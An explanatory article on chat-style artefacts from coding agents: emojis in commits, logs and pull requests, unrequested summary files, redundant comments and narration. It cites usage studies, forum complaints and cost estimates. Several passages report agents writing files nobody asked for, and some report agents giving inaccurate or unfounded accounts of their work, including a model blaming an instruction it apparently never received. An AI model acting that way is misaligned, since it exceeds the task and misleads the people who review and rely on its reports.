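# Chat-style artefacts in agentic coding output: emojis, summary files, comments and narration

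## What does a coding agent write besides code?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin. Besides code, an agent writes a good deal of prose: comments in the code, messages for the program to log when it runs, entries in the project's version history, documents, and an account of the work for whoever requested it.

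A chat-style artefact is text or decoration that would better suit a chat window but that an agent has put into code, a file, a log or the version history. The habit takes four main forms. Agents decorate version history and logs with emojis. They write summary files that nobody requested to describe their own work, usually in Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists). They add comments that repeat the code in English. They also narrate, telling the user what they are about to do, what they are doing and how well it went. Narration does belong in the chat window, so the problem is its length and tone.

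### The agent loop

A language model only takes in text and produces text. The program around it, which runs commands on its behalf and shows its messages to the user, is the harness; Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines it as the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees. The core of a harness is small. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, presents Ark, a deliberately minimal agent for teaching and research, whose main loop takes 18 lines of Python. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's commercial product:

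1. The user types a request, such as "fix the off-by-one error in the date parser and commit the fix".
2. The harness assembles a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions, a list of available tools, the developer's own instructions and the request.
3. The model replies with a message for the user or with a tool call, which is a structured request to read a file, write one or run a command.
4. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
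5. When a reply contains no tool call, the loop stops and the harness shows that reply to the user.

Anthropic's developer documentation includes an example in which the request is to fix the failing tests in one file. The model runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the two files involved, edits one, runs the tests again, and ends with a single sentence: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

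In Codex, Bolin explains, a turn always ends with a message to the user, even when the user wanted only code, because the message signals that the work is over. Valente instead instructs the model in Ark to finish with a patch (a list of lines to remove and add) and nothing else. So the people who build the product decide whether there is a closing message, though its length and cheerfulness depend on the model and its instructions.

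Those instructions come from two places. The vendor's are in the system prompt, which the harness sends with every request because the model retains nothing between requests. Valente's system prompt began at 13 lines and grew to 33 as faults turned up; one added line forbids the model to edit a file it has not read. Vendors have also used system prompts to discourage chat-style artefacts. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Claude Code's prompt used to include "default to writing no comments" and a ban on planning or analysis documents the user had not requested. For its newest models, Anthropic has replaced such rules with an instruction to match the comment density of the surrounding code.

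The developer's instructions go in an instruction file in the project, typically CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. These files are common. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 open-source repositories, with median lengths between about 340 and 535 words depending on the tool. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message right after the system prompt, and Anthropic warns that the model treats the contents as context rather than enforced configuration, so the model may not follow a line such as "no emojis".

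Once the edit works, the agent can record it in Git, the version-control system that most projects use. A commit is a saved set of changes with a message attached. A pull request submits one or more commits, with a title and description, for a project's maintainers to review before merging. Some of the wording in these places comes from the tool's instructions rather than the model's own tendencies. Claude Code has built-in instructions for writing commits and pull requests, and may have the model add a line crediting itself as co-author. Anthropic provides settings to remove both the instructions and the credit line.

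### An invented example

The following case is invented. A JavaScript project has a function that turns text such as "2026-03-14" into a date. JavaScript's `Date` counts months from zero, so the function passes 3 for March and gets April. The user asks an agent to fix the off-by-one error and commit the fix. The agent makes this edit, in which a minus sign marks a line it removed and a plus sign a line it added:

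```diff
 function parseDate(text) {
   const [year, month, day] = text.split("-").map(Number);
+  console.log("✅ Date parsed successfully!");
+  // Subtract 1 from the month
-  return new Date(year, month, day);
+  return new Date(year, month - 1, day);
 }
```

It commits the change with the message "🚀 Fix off-by-one error in date parser". Then it writes a new file, FIX_SUMMARY.md:

```markdown
# Date Parser Fix Summary

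## Problem
The date parser had an off-by-one error in the month.

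## Solution
Subtracted 1 from the month.

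## Result
✅ Dates now parse correctly!
```

Its final message to the user is "🎉 All done! The off-by-one error is gone and your date parser now works perfectly!"

| Output | Did the user ask for it? | What a terse colleague would have left |
|---|---|---|
| `month - 1` | Yes | The same |
| Comment: "Subtract 1 from the month" | No | Nothing, or "Date counts months from 0" |
| Log line with a tick | No | Nothing |
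| Commit message with a rocket | The commit, yes; the rocket, no | "Fix month off by one in parseDate", then "Date counts months from 0, so March came out as April." |
| FIX_SUMMARY.md | No | No file |
| Celebratory final message | A reply, yes; the celebration, no | "Fixed and committed. parseDate was returning the following month." |

The colleague writes less overall but more in the commit message, the only place where the cause of the bug is explained. The agent describes the fix in the comment, the commit, the file and the final message, but never mentions that months count from zero. Its log line is worse than redundant because it logs success before the date exists, and would do so even if the input were "hello".

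### Where the text ends up, and who reads it

Each piece of that output has a destination, and destinations differ in who reads them and for how long.

| Destination | Readers | How long the text lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The user, at once or on returning; a script, in unattended runs; the model itself, later in the session | The session, plus a transcript on one machine |
| Source file | Maintainers, perhaps years later; any agent that opens the file | Until someone edits or deletes the line |
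| Log | Operators, search tools, log parsers | As long as the operator keeps logs |
| Commit message | Reviewers now; a maintainer tracing a bug in two years; later agents | As long as the repository's history |
| Pull request | The reviewer who decides whether to merge; later, anyone asking why the change went in | As long as the hosting service keeps it |
| Document | The user, teammates, later agent sessions | Until someone deletes it |

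A coding agent's chat messages can have different recipients. Users of Claude Code may watch it work, redirect it or step away, and those who step away need a report that those who watch do not. Claude Code also runs with no user present, inside scripts that parse its output, where congratulatory messages serve no purpose. Bolin notes that the harness also adds earlier messages to the model's prompt for each new turn, so narration uses up part of the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can handle at once.

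Sources disagree about how long chat text survives. Guo (2026), in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, complains that the reasoning behind a change sits in transcripts that vanish with the session. Anthropic documents that Claude Code writes every message to a local file so that the user can resume later. In practice Guo's complaint mostly stands, because a new session starts without the old conversation and a colleague who downloads the repository does not get the transcript.

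Text in source files lasts much longer. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source repositories. Agents' lines went unmodified for at least as long as human lines in the same repositories. With every pull request weighted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that at any given moment an agent's line was about 17% less likely to change than a human one. Few lines change soon after merging, whoever wrote them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that 12.0% of Devin's lines changed within 14 days, compared with 8.3% for agents under human supervision and 9.6% for people. If comments last as long as the lines around them, a comment like "Subtract 1 from the month" will probably still be in the file after everyone has forgotten the bug.

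The log line is in the same file, but the program prints it every time it parses a date. Another program often reads the output first, searching for fixed patterns.

Commit messages last longest, and both people and agents now read them. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, argues that the message is the natural place to record why a change happened, because it stays attached to that exact change and later agents can look it up with ordinary Git commands. Stetsenko thinks agents waste this opportunity by summarising the diff, which the reader already has. *Lore* is a proposal without experiments, but there is some evidence that later agents use what they find. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, had agents repair 453 patches, written by other agents, that had broken working tests. Some attempts started from the broken code alone. Others also had a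 history that split the patch into small commits with messages, plus a pointer to the commit where the tests probably began to fail. With the history, the success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for another. In a smaller trial of four more models, two improved, one stayed level and one did slightly worse.

The researchers did not vary message quality separately, so it is unknown how much of that gain came from the messages. Individual runs suggest that a commit message can help or hurt the next agent, depending on whether it is true. In one run, a message explained that a newly added call kept processed XML elements from counting as unexpected input. The repair agent kept the call and moved it to the right place, whereas an attempt without the history had deleted it and broken three other tests. In another run, a message described some deleted line breaks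 as "redundant", although deleting them was the bug. The agent found the correct repair but kept returning to the message, wondered whether the tests were wrong, and ran out of steps without changing anything. On a second attempt with the same message, the agent hesitated in the same way before making the repair.

Pull request descriptions matter most to the people deciding what to merge, who have a lot to read. Jiang and colleagues cite a company report that AI produced three quarters of new code at Google in April 2026, and that engineers still had to review and approve it.

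Documents are the hardest kind of output to judge. A file such as FIX_SUMMARY.md is clutter after a one-line fix, but Anthropic, in an older guide to its Claude 4 models, recommended free-form progress notes for long tasks, where a new session has to continue the previous session's work. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model wrote files such as SUMMARY.md and CHANGELOG.md without prompting, both for the user and for its own later reference. Cognition found these notes useful in certain cases, but less effective than the memory system it had already built.

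### A taste from chat, or useful work?

One explanation for all four habits is preference training, which companies use to train chat models. People compare several answers to the same question and pick the one they like best; sometimes other models do this instead. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. If people tend to favour chat replies with headings, ticks and an encouraging close, the model will learn to supply them. It may then also put them in commit messages, even though nobody compared commit messages during training.

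The rival explanation is that some of this text is useful to a reader, such as a user who was away while the agent worked, a reviewer, or the agent itself in a later session. Cognition's observations give this some support. Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes as its context window filled up, which a habit of summarising learned from chat would not obviously explain. Cognition took the note-taking as a sign that Anthropic had trained the model to store its state in files, but it inferred this from the model's behaviour without seeing the training.

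The central question is whether chat-style artefacts reflect a taste that models learned in conversation and misapply in code, or whether some of the text is useful. The answer may differ within a single line of output. A maintainer reading the invented commit message in two years would lose nothing if the rocket emoji were missing, but without the words after it, they would have to work out from the diff alone what the change was for.

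## How common are emojis in agents' commits, logs and pull requests, and what harm do they do?

Agents use emojis often enough that some teams write rules against them, but there are few actual counts. These cover pull requests better than commits or logs, and mostly concern models from 2025. The harm is easier to identify than the frequency, because it mainly affects programs that read the text.

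### Pull requests

In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents. They measured how many emojis, headings, list items, code blocks and polite phrases such as "happy to" each description contained per 1,000 characters. They also recorded the description's length, the size of the change and the form of the title. To put these measures on one scale, they converted each value to a standardised score, z = (x − μ) / σ, where μ is the mean over all the pull requests and σ is the standard deviation. An agent's score on a measure is the average of its z values, so a positive score means the agent is above the dataset's average.

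Claude Code stood out for long descriptions with emojis. The researchers suggest that the emojis make the text easier to read, but they did not test this on readers. The table shows each agent's style and the outcomes of its pull requests. The pull request counts come from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which uses the same data.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Median time until merged or closed | Style of description |
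|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 0.02 hours | Many headings and lists |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 0.90 hours | Mostly plain text, polite |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 1.95 hours | Long, with emojis |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 8.91 hours | Few headings and lists |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 13.0 hours | Long, with many code blocks |

These merge rates don't show whether emojis affect merging, because they compare agents that differ in much besides their use of emojis. Watanabe and colleagues warn that task type, code complexity and the habits of each repository may explain the differences. Codex's median of 0.02 hours is just over a minute, which is hardly enough time to read a description and be put off by it. In many of those cases, developers had probably already looked at the code and were merging their own pull requests. Claude Code's reviewers wrote the longest comments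 and the largest share of positive ones, so there is no sign that the emojis annoyed them, though that comparison has the same weaknesses.

Such associations can be misleading, as a result on commit messages shows. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) graded 2,823 messages that agents had written for security-related changes. When a message explained both what had changed and why, maintainers accepted the pull request 45.6% of the time, compared with 58.0% for poorer messages. Explaining a change is unlikely to make reviewers reject it, and for Claude Code and Copilot taken separately, the acceptance rates were about the same either way. To find out whether emojis affect merging, someone would have to compare descriptions with and without emojis by the same agent in the same repositories, ideally after removing the emojis from a random half.

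### What the emoji score counts

Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests and Claude Code 1.4%, so an above-average score mostly means that an agent used more emojis than Codex. Because the score is standardised, it also doesn't show how many emojis an agent used. An agent could score well above average with one emoji per description if the others used almost none.

Dividing by length makes this worse. A 200-character description with one emoji has a density of 5 per 1,000 characters, while a 3,000-character description with nine emojis has a density of 3, though most readers would call the longer one more decorated.

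Emoji counts also depend on which characters are included. Watanabe and colleagues identified emojis by their Unicode numbers, giving U+1F600 to U+1F64F as an example range. That range holds smiling faces and a few gestures. It excludes the tick (U+2705), the rocket (U+1F680) and the party popper (U+1F389), which are all the emojis in the invented date-parser fix. The paper does not list the other ranges, but they probably covered more than faces. Claude Code's descriptions from that period feature rockets, targets and ticks far more than faces, so it would hardly have stood out in a count of faces alone. The plain check mark "✓" (U+2713), which agents also use often, is not an emoji by Unicode's definition, so a careful emoji count would leave it out.

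Some of the emojis come from the tool rather than the model. In mid-2025, Claude Code's standard footer had a robot emoji followed by "Generated with Claude Code", and a second line crediting Claude as co-author. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), who built the dataset in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, found Claude Code's pull requests by searching GitHub for the co-author line, because the tool works under the developer's own account. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, confirmed that this line appears in all 458 Claude Code pull requests left after cleaning the data. The sample therefore leaves out developers who had switched the footer off, and nearly every pull request in it probably contains the robot emoji.

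Ghaleb also showed how much such boilerplate can distort measures of style. In that study, 84% of Devin's commit messages ran to several lines with footers included, compared with 28% when footers were removed. Watanabe and colleagues do not describe removing footers before counting, so an unknown part of Claude Code's emoji score comes from the robot emoji in its footer. The footer cannot account for the whole score, because one Claude Code pull request from July 2025 had a rocket emoji in its title and a target emoji in its first heading. In another, Claude Code wrote "Mission Accomplished" after fixing 80 style warnings.

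Projects disagree about whether they want the AI attribution footer. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, among projects that give agents rules for commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting the AI and 3.5% require it.

### Commit messages and logs

*The Emoji Commit Index*, a blog post by Allstacks, draws on 37 million commits by customers of the company, which sells software for analysing engineering teams. Until 2022, about 25% of the organisations had at least one emoji commit in a given month. By late 2025, nearly 75% did. Allstacks treats the rise as a sign that companies are trying AI tools.

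That may be right, but the data cannot prove it, because Allstacks infers AI use from the emojis instead of identifying AI commits separately. The measure is also very sensitive, because a company counts if it makes just one emoji commit in a month. On any given day, 85% of the organisations made none. The figure would also rise if companies simply made more commits. If one commit in a thousand has an emoji, a company that makes 300 commits a month has a 26% chance of at least one emoji commit, and a company that makes 1,400 has a 75% chance. Commit volume has probably not grown almost fivefold across Allstacks' customers, so extra commits would explain only part of the rise.

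In *We're building the next high level coding language without realizing it*, a conference talk based on Allstacks data, Freeman reports that AI-assisted commits contain 340% more emojis than human ones, or 4.4 times as many. Without the base rate, we can't tell whether that means 4.4 emojis per thousand commits instead of one, or 44 per hundred instead of ten.

*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of commits, suggests that agents' messages differ from people's mainly in length. It covers 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, with the latest commits dating from August 2026. In the typical repository, Claude Code's median message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. The team removed attribution lines before measuring, so these don't explain the gap. The study also measured formatting and Markdown structure, but none of those differences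 were large enough to make its list of notable effects. These measures don't count emojis, but the results suggest that an agent's commit message is easier to recognise by its length than by its decoration.

Horikawa and colleagues found that human messages were longer in 2023 and 2024 than in 2020 and 2021, before coding agents arrived, and have lengthened again since. Anyone who compares today's agents with people from earlier years, as a reader of a chart over time might, will wrongly attribute some of that change to the agents. The "human" group is also uncertain, because it includes any AI-written commit whose author removed the signature.

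There is less evidence on logs, and it doesn't clearly show agents writing more excitedly than people. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, examined 4,550 pull requests by agents and 3,276 by people. Agents' and people's log messages were about equally long in most repositories. Where both groups touched logging, agents added more log lines per thousand lines of code, but mostly because their changes were smaller, and small changes have denser logging whoever makes them. When the researchers looked at individual messages, confirmations such as "operation completed" seemed more common in the logs written by people.

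That study covers calls to logging functions, such as `logger.info` in Java or `console.log` in JavaScript, but not ordinary print statements. Agents may well put most of their ticks in the output it leaves out, such as the progress messages of a setup script. Some developers who use agents daily say they never have to remove an emoji. Others say they see none in code or comments but find green ticks and red crosses in the status output of shell scripts.

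All the pull request figures come from a dataset that stops at August 1, 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*). Vendors have since replaced the models behind those figures several times, so Claude Code's emoji score and merge rate may no longer describe the tool.

### Emojis that people want

Some emojis in version history are deliberate, and an agent that adds them can be following the project's own practice. The gitmoji convention, which dates from 2016, assigns a meaning to each emoji at the start of a commit message, such as sparkles for a new feature or a bug for a bug fix. This lets a maintainer scan a list of commits for fixes. Some commit-writing tools offer gitmoji as an option, and Allstacks notes that GitHub Copilot's message generator follows the repository's style, including its emojis.

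Allstacks believes that models picked up emojis from repositories that use Gitmoji. If so, a rocket in a commit message may be an imitation of human commits, and reward models that favour decorated answers aren't needed to explain it. A model that had learned the convention should choose emojis by Gitmoji's key, in which a rocket stands for a deployment. The invented message "🚀 Fix off-by-one error in date parser" would be wrong by that key, and a reader who relied on it would think that the commit had deployed something. If a model puts a rocket on any change that went well, the reward-model explanation seems more likely.

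Emojis can make logs easier to scan, because a red cross stands out in a thousand lines of grey text. The word ERROR in a fixed position is nearly as visible, and every search tool can find it. Freeman claims that teams whose AI-written messages contain emojis report 45% faster comprehension in code review, but a team's own estimate of its reading speed is weak evidence, and the messages were also longer.

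### How a tick can crash a script

The best-documented problem with emojis is technical. Computers store text as bytes, and an encoding defines which bytes stand for which character. UTF-8, the modern standard, covers every Unicode character. Older encodings such as Windows-1252, still the default in parts of Windows in Western Europe and the Americas, can represent at most 256 characters, which don't include a tick.

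Suppose an agent writes a Python script that updates a database and finishes with this line:

```python
print("✅ Update complete")
```

On a Windows machine with a version of Python before 3.15, the following can happen:

1. The developer runs the script in a terminal. Python sends the text to the window through an interface that accepts all of Unicode, and the tick appears.
2. That night a scheduler runs the same script and captures its output through a pipe, a channel that passes text from one program to another. Python now falls back on the machine's legacy encoding.
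3. Python looks for the tick in Windows-1252 and does not find it. By default it treats this as an error and raises `UnicodeEncodeError`.
4. Nothing in the script handles the error, so the script stops and reports failure to the scheduler, although it had already updated the database.
5. If the scheduler retries failed jobs, it updates the database again.

An agent that wrote and tested the script on a Mac or Linux, where UTF-8 is normal, would never see the problem. Python 3.15, released in 2026, makes UTF-8 the default everywhere, so the script no longer crashes. On older versions, developers can get the same behaviour by setting the environment variable `PYTHONUTF8` to 1.

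The change to Python does not help if the receiving program still uses a different encoding. UTF-8 stores the tick as three bytes, and a program that reads them as Windows-1252 displays "âœ…". If the program reads them as Latin-1, a similar encoding, the last byte becomes a control code meaning "next line". Some functions, including Python's `splitlines`, treat that code as a line break and split the log entry in two.

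A check mark can stop a script in PowerShell, the Windows scripting language, from running at all. The older version that ships with Windows reads a script in a legacy encoding, such as Windows-1252, unless the file begins with a special marker. In the line `Write-Host "✓ Done"`, the last byte of the check mark is a curly quotation mark in Windows-1252, and PowerShell treats curly quotation marks like straight ones. The string therefore ends right after the garbled check mark, the final quotation mark opens a new string that never closes, and PowerShell rejects the whole file. The error message reports a missing quotation mark, even though the developer can see it on the screen.

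Emojis can also break software that matches exact text, even when they are encoded correctly. If a test requires a program to print exactly "Import finished" and an agent changes the message to "✅ Import finished!", the test fails although the import works. Similarly, if a monitoring tool raises an alarm for every line that begins with ERROR and an agent puts a red cross in front of the word, the tool misses the error. This is probably the worst case, because the program still runs and the log looks fine to a person, so nobody learns of the problem until they need the alarm.

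### A team that removed its emojis

*No Emojis — Ever* (Swanson, 2026) bans emojis in claudetools, one team's public repository. Swanson cites PowerShell parsing errors, broken display in terminals, and log files corrupted for tools that expect ASCII (the basic English character set) or Latin-1. The rule prescribes markers such as [OK] and [ERROR] instead, and exempts web pages that show emojis to users on purpose.

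In January 2026 an agent replaced the emojis in a codebase and recorded the work in a Markdown document, azcomputerguru's *Code Fixes Applied* (2026), which gives the total as "38+" replacements in 20 files. The first figure is too low, since the document's own itemised counts add up to at least 106. The second is too high as a count of files that had emojis, since the document lists three of the 20 as needing no fix, although its summary of changes shows edits to all three.

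One of the replacements shows how a program can come to depend on a decorative symbol. A module that condensed earlier output searched for a tick and extracted the text after it. If the agent had replaced the ticks in the output but not updated that search, the module would have found nothing and raised no error. The agent noticed this and changed the search to look for [OK] and [PASS].

Three days later the team extended the ban to documentation and replaced emojis in 58 Markdown files. The clean-up report seems to have been one of them, and some of its text no longer makes sense. Its list of replacements now includes an entry in which "[ERROR] Error" becomes "[ERROR] Error". It also quotes the search command that had found no remaining emojis, but that command now contains `[ERROR]` and `[OK]`. Square brackets in a search pattern mean "any one of these letters", so the command as printed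 would match almost every file in the project. The report also still has 17 plain check marks in its lists of verified files and success criteria.

The report's criteria for success include the existence of the report itself, which suggests that someone had asked for it. If no one had, it would be a second chat-style artefact, created while removing the first.

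## Why do agents write summary files that nobody asked for?

Complaints about summary files multiplied after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025. Some of the files serve as the agent's memory on long tasks, but that doesn't explain why an agent would write a report on a two-line change.

### The complaints of autumn 2025

The most informative report comes from a forum thread titled *Sonnet 4.5*, in which a developer describes switching from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. With the same prompts, Sonnet 4 had never produced summary documents, but Sonnet 4.5 produced them every time, usually several at once and on one occasion five.

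Other users complained that agents wrote more prose than code. *Agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 is creating a lot of unnecessary .md* (Rubanskyi, 2025) reports that Rovo Dev, an agent from the software company Atlassian, created two or three new files of 60 or more lines for changes of about 20 lines. *Claude Haiku 4.5 auto create .md file for small enhance* describes Anthropic's smaller model creating several files for a two-line change in Cursor. *Getting insane amount of .md files* reports about 2,000 lines of Markdown for 200 to 400 lines of code.

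The files typically have capitalised names and sit in the repository's root folder. *How to stop AI agents from littering your codebase with Markdown files* (2025) shows a root folder containing files such as IMPLEMENTATION_PLAN.md, CODE_REVIEW.md, TEST_REPORTS.md and TEST_RESULTS.md. In *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown “Work Summary” Files?*, Sonnet 4.5 left a summary, a full account of the implementation, a set of flow diagrams, a template reference and a deployment guide after one change to a notification system. Programmers conventionally use capitalised names in the root folder for files that newcomers should read first, such as README.md, so a report on a bug fix looks as important as the introduction to the project.

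Forum threads are good evidence that the behaviour exists. Cursor's staff confirmed it as a known issue with Claude models, and the developer who kept the same prompts made a rough before-and-after comparison, which is stronger evidence than a complaint alone. But threads can't show how common the files are, because people who never get them have little reason to post. One person who replied in the notification thread used the larger Claude Opus 4.5 every day and had seen none.

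We also can't tell from the threads whether the model or the harness causes the summary files. Cursor updates its product often and may have changed its system prompt in the same weeks.

The habit began before Sonnet 4.5, which probably made it much stronger. In *Claude models WITH CURSOR constantly (& wastefully) generate .md docs files*, a developer describes deleting hundreds of Markdown files, many of which Claude models had written between July and September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 was available for only the last two days of that period. An earlier thread, *Why is Claude 4 on Cursor suddenly creating new files for EVERYTHING*, has a similar complaint about the previous generation.

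### Current models

The loudest complaints are about Sonnet 4.5, which few people still use because Anthropic has retired it on its own platforms. The habit has since changed but not disappeared. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the reports, Markdown documents and summaries Opus 5 writes to disk are often longer than those of earlier models. It suggests telling the model to match a document's length to the task and to leave out filler sections and redundant summaries.

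That warning is about the length of files, and a model could write longer files but fewer unwanted ones. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* does say that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files. Opus 5.5 has since replaced Opus 5 as the newest Opus model. Anthropic's list of changes between the two has no entry for file length, so the newer model's files may be just as long.

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) provides the best count of what agents do with such files. It analyses 557 real sessions that developers contributed to a public dataset, 380 of them with Claude Code. Agents read, searched, created or edited documentation 3,033 times, and 25.1% of those events involved what Gao and Chen call working notes, meaning plans, brainstorms, review logs and similar files that the agent writes for its own use. Events involving working notes made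 up under 1% of everything the agents did.

It is unclear how many of these notes were unrequested. Gao and Chen attribute 70.2% of documentation events to the agent's initiative or the needs of its current work, but they looked back only four events for a cause. If a user asked for a report at the start and the agent wrote it fifty steps later, the report would probably count as the agent's idea. A language model also sorted most of the ambiguous files into categories, and no person has checked its labels.

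### Notes as memory

A long task can fill an agent's context window. The harness then has to shorten the conversation or start a new one, and anything that wasn't written down is lost. Files survive, so an agent that records its progress in one can pick up where it stopped.

Sonnet 4.5 had a particular reason to write such notes, because it could track how much of its context window remained. According to Anthropic, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have this ability, and they are the two models users complained about most. Anthropic recommends keeping progress notes, and its sample file, progress.txt, contains what the agent has fixed, which failing test to investigate next, and a warning not to remove tests.

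Cognition's experience with Devin fits this explanation, since Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes as its window filled up. The notes were not very good memory, though. When Cognition relied on them in place of its own system, performance fell, partly because the model had paraphrased the task and left out important details. Sometimes the model spent more tokens on the summaries than on solving the problem. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text and companies bill for it.)

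Gao and Chen's data suggest that agents do go back to their notes. The agents read working notes 382 times and wrote or edited them 367 times. These totals don't show that every note was read, because a few plans may account for most of the reads. Agents may also have read some notes only to edit them, without carrying any information over to a later session.

Memory poorly explains why agents write summary files on small tasks. A two-line change should not come close to filling a context window, although Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated the space it had left. The user with 2,000 lines of Markdown had chosen the version of Sonnet 4.5 with a million-token window, five times the usual size. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also created extra files, even though they don't track their remaining context.

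The contents of the files are a problem too. A note for the next session should list the remaining work, as progress.txt does. The invented FIX_SUMMARY.md has no next step, because the work is finished, and it omits the cause of the bug. It reads like a report to a client. So does FINAL_REPORT_SUMMARY.md, which one user saw Haiku 4.5 write in several versions before the user stopped it manually.

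One could test the memory explanation by giving a context-aware model the same small fix many times, with its context window already 10%, 50% or 90% full of unrelated text. If the model writes summary files as memory, it should write more of them as the window fills. If it writes just as many at 10% as at 90%, something else is producing them.

### Does a short reply push the report into a file?

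Many system prompts tell the model to keep its chat messages brief. If training has also given the model a strong tendency to report on finished work, it may write the report to a file, where no length limit applies. This is a conjecture with little evidence to support it.

Some anecdotes in *Claude 4.5 sonnet keeps writing long .md files* are consistent with the idea that the model will produce a report somewhere and instructions affect only where. When one user forbade Markdown files, the model wrote the same reports as .txt files. Another user asked for reports in the chat and thought this made separate documents less likely. A third got rid of the files with two rules, one against summary files and one against summarising the changes at all.

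Rubanskyi's experience suggests otherwise. The files almost duplicated what the agent had already written in the console, so they weren't replacing the console report. Opus 5 is also hard to explain this way, because Anthropic describes both its chat replies and its files as longer than before.

An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply. Take one model, one harness and a few dozen small coding tasks, and run each task several times under three instructions chosen at random:

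1. No instruction about the length of the final message.
2. "Keep the final message to two sentences."
3. "Put a full report of the work in the final message."

The experimenter would then separately count the words in the chat and in any files the task did not require. If reports move between the chat and files, the second instruction should produce more words in files than the first, and the third should produce fewer. If the "two sentences" instruction simply makes the model more concise, both counts should fall. The experimenter would first have to remove the harness's own instructions about length and documents, or every run would already be under the second instruction.

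### Did the harness ask for the files?

Several users suspected that Cursor had put a request for documentation in its system prompt. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps creating useless .md, .sh, .txt or test files*, one of them asked the model why it kept writing reports and was told, in effect, "because you asked me to". The developer with hundreds of files got a longer answer, which described a "hardcoded" pattern that required explanatory documents for complex work, and took this as a sign of a hidden instruction.

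A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because it can be wrong even when it sounds plausible and specific. The model may be repeating a real line from its system prompt or making up a rule to fit what it has just done, and we could only tell which by reading the prompt.

Comparisons between products are more useful. The same developer reported that the problem did not occur in Claude Code, which runs the same models under a different system prompt. But people also reported summary files in Rovo Dev and GitHub Copilot, and Cognition saw them in Devin. These companies are unlikely to have all added the same unwanted request to their system prompts in the same season. The user with the five notification files did not see the habit when using other companies' models in Cursor. Most of this evidence suggests that the habit comes from the model.

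The harness can still make a difference, because it can suppress a habit as well as cause one. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Code once banned unrequested planning documents, and if the ban was in force at the time, it could explain why that developer saw no files there. A harness can also include instructions to write notes for good reasons. For products that save context to files, Anthropic suggests telling the model to save its progress before the context window refreshes. A model that overapplied such an instruction on a five-minute task would produce the kind of file that users complained about.

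### What a summary costs

The date-parser example gives an idea of the money involved. Anthropic's *Pricing* equates 10 kilobytes of text with about 2,500 tokens, or four bytes per token. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million tokens of output. To make the fix, the model writes out the old line and the new one, which come to 76 bytes or about 19 tokens. FIX_SUMMARY.md has 176 bytes, or about 44 tokens. Leaving aside the model's thinking and the formatting around each tool call:

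- Fix: 19 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.00038
- Summary: 44 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.00088

The summary costs more than twice as much as the fix, but both cost less than a tenth of a cent.

The extra step costs more than the words in the summary. Unless the model creates the file alongside another tool call, the harness has to send the whole conversation to the model again. Anthropic heavily discounts recently cached text, which costs $0.20 per million tokens for Opus 5.5. If the conversation has reached 20,000 tokens, including the system prompt and tool descriptions, the extra request costs $0.004, and the summary costs about half a cent in total.

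Later sessions pay only if the agent opens the file. Its text then enters the cache at $5 per million tokens, and each further request in that session reads it again at $0.20 per million. For a file of *s* tokens and a session with *n* further requests, the cost in dollars is

*s* × (5 + 0.2*n*) / 1,000,000

In a session with 30 further requests, FIX_SUMMARY.md costs about $0.0005, so over two such sessions it costs more than it did to write. The table applies the same prices to the larger cases from the forums, assuming 40 bytes per line. It leaves out the cost of the extra requests needed to write or open the files.

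| Files | Tokens | Cost to write | Cost per later session that reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIX_SUMMARY.md | 44 | $0.0009 | $0.0005 |
| Three files of 60 lines | 1,800 | $0.04 | $0.02 |
| 2,000 lines of Markdown | 20,000 | $0.40 | $0.22 |

For small files, the developer's time matters far more. A developer who earns $60 an hour earns half a cent in 0.3 seconds, and nobody can notice a file, open it, decide it is useless and delete it that quickly.

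The files add noticeably to the model bill when they are long and the agent maintains them. The developer with hundreds of files reported that each was at least several hundred lines long, and that the agent updated the relevant ones whenever it changed the code. For each update, the agent has to read the old text and write new text at the output price. That developer's most expensive months were the ones with the most documentation, but they may also have been the months with the most coding, so we can't tell from the bill how much the files alone cost.

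### When a summary stops being true

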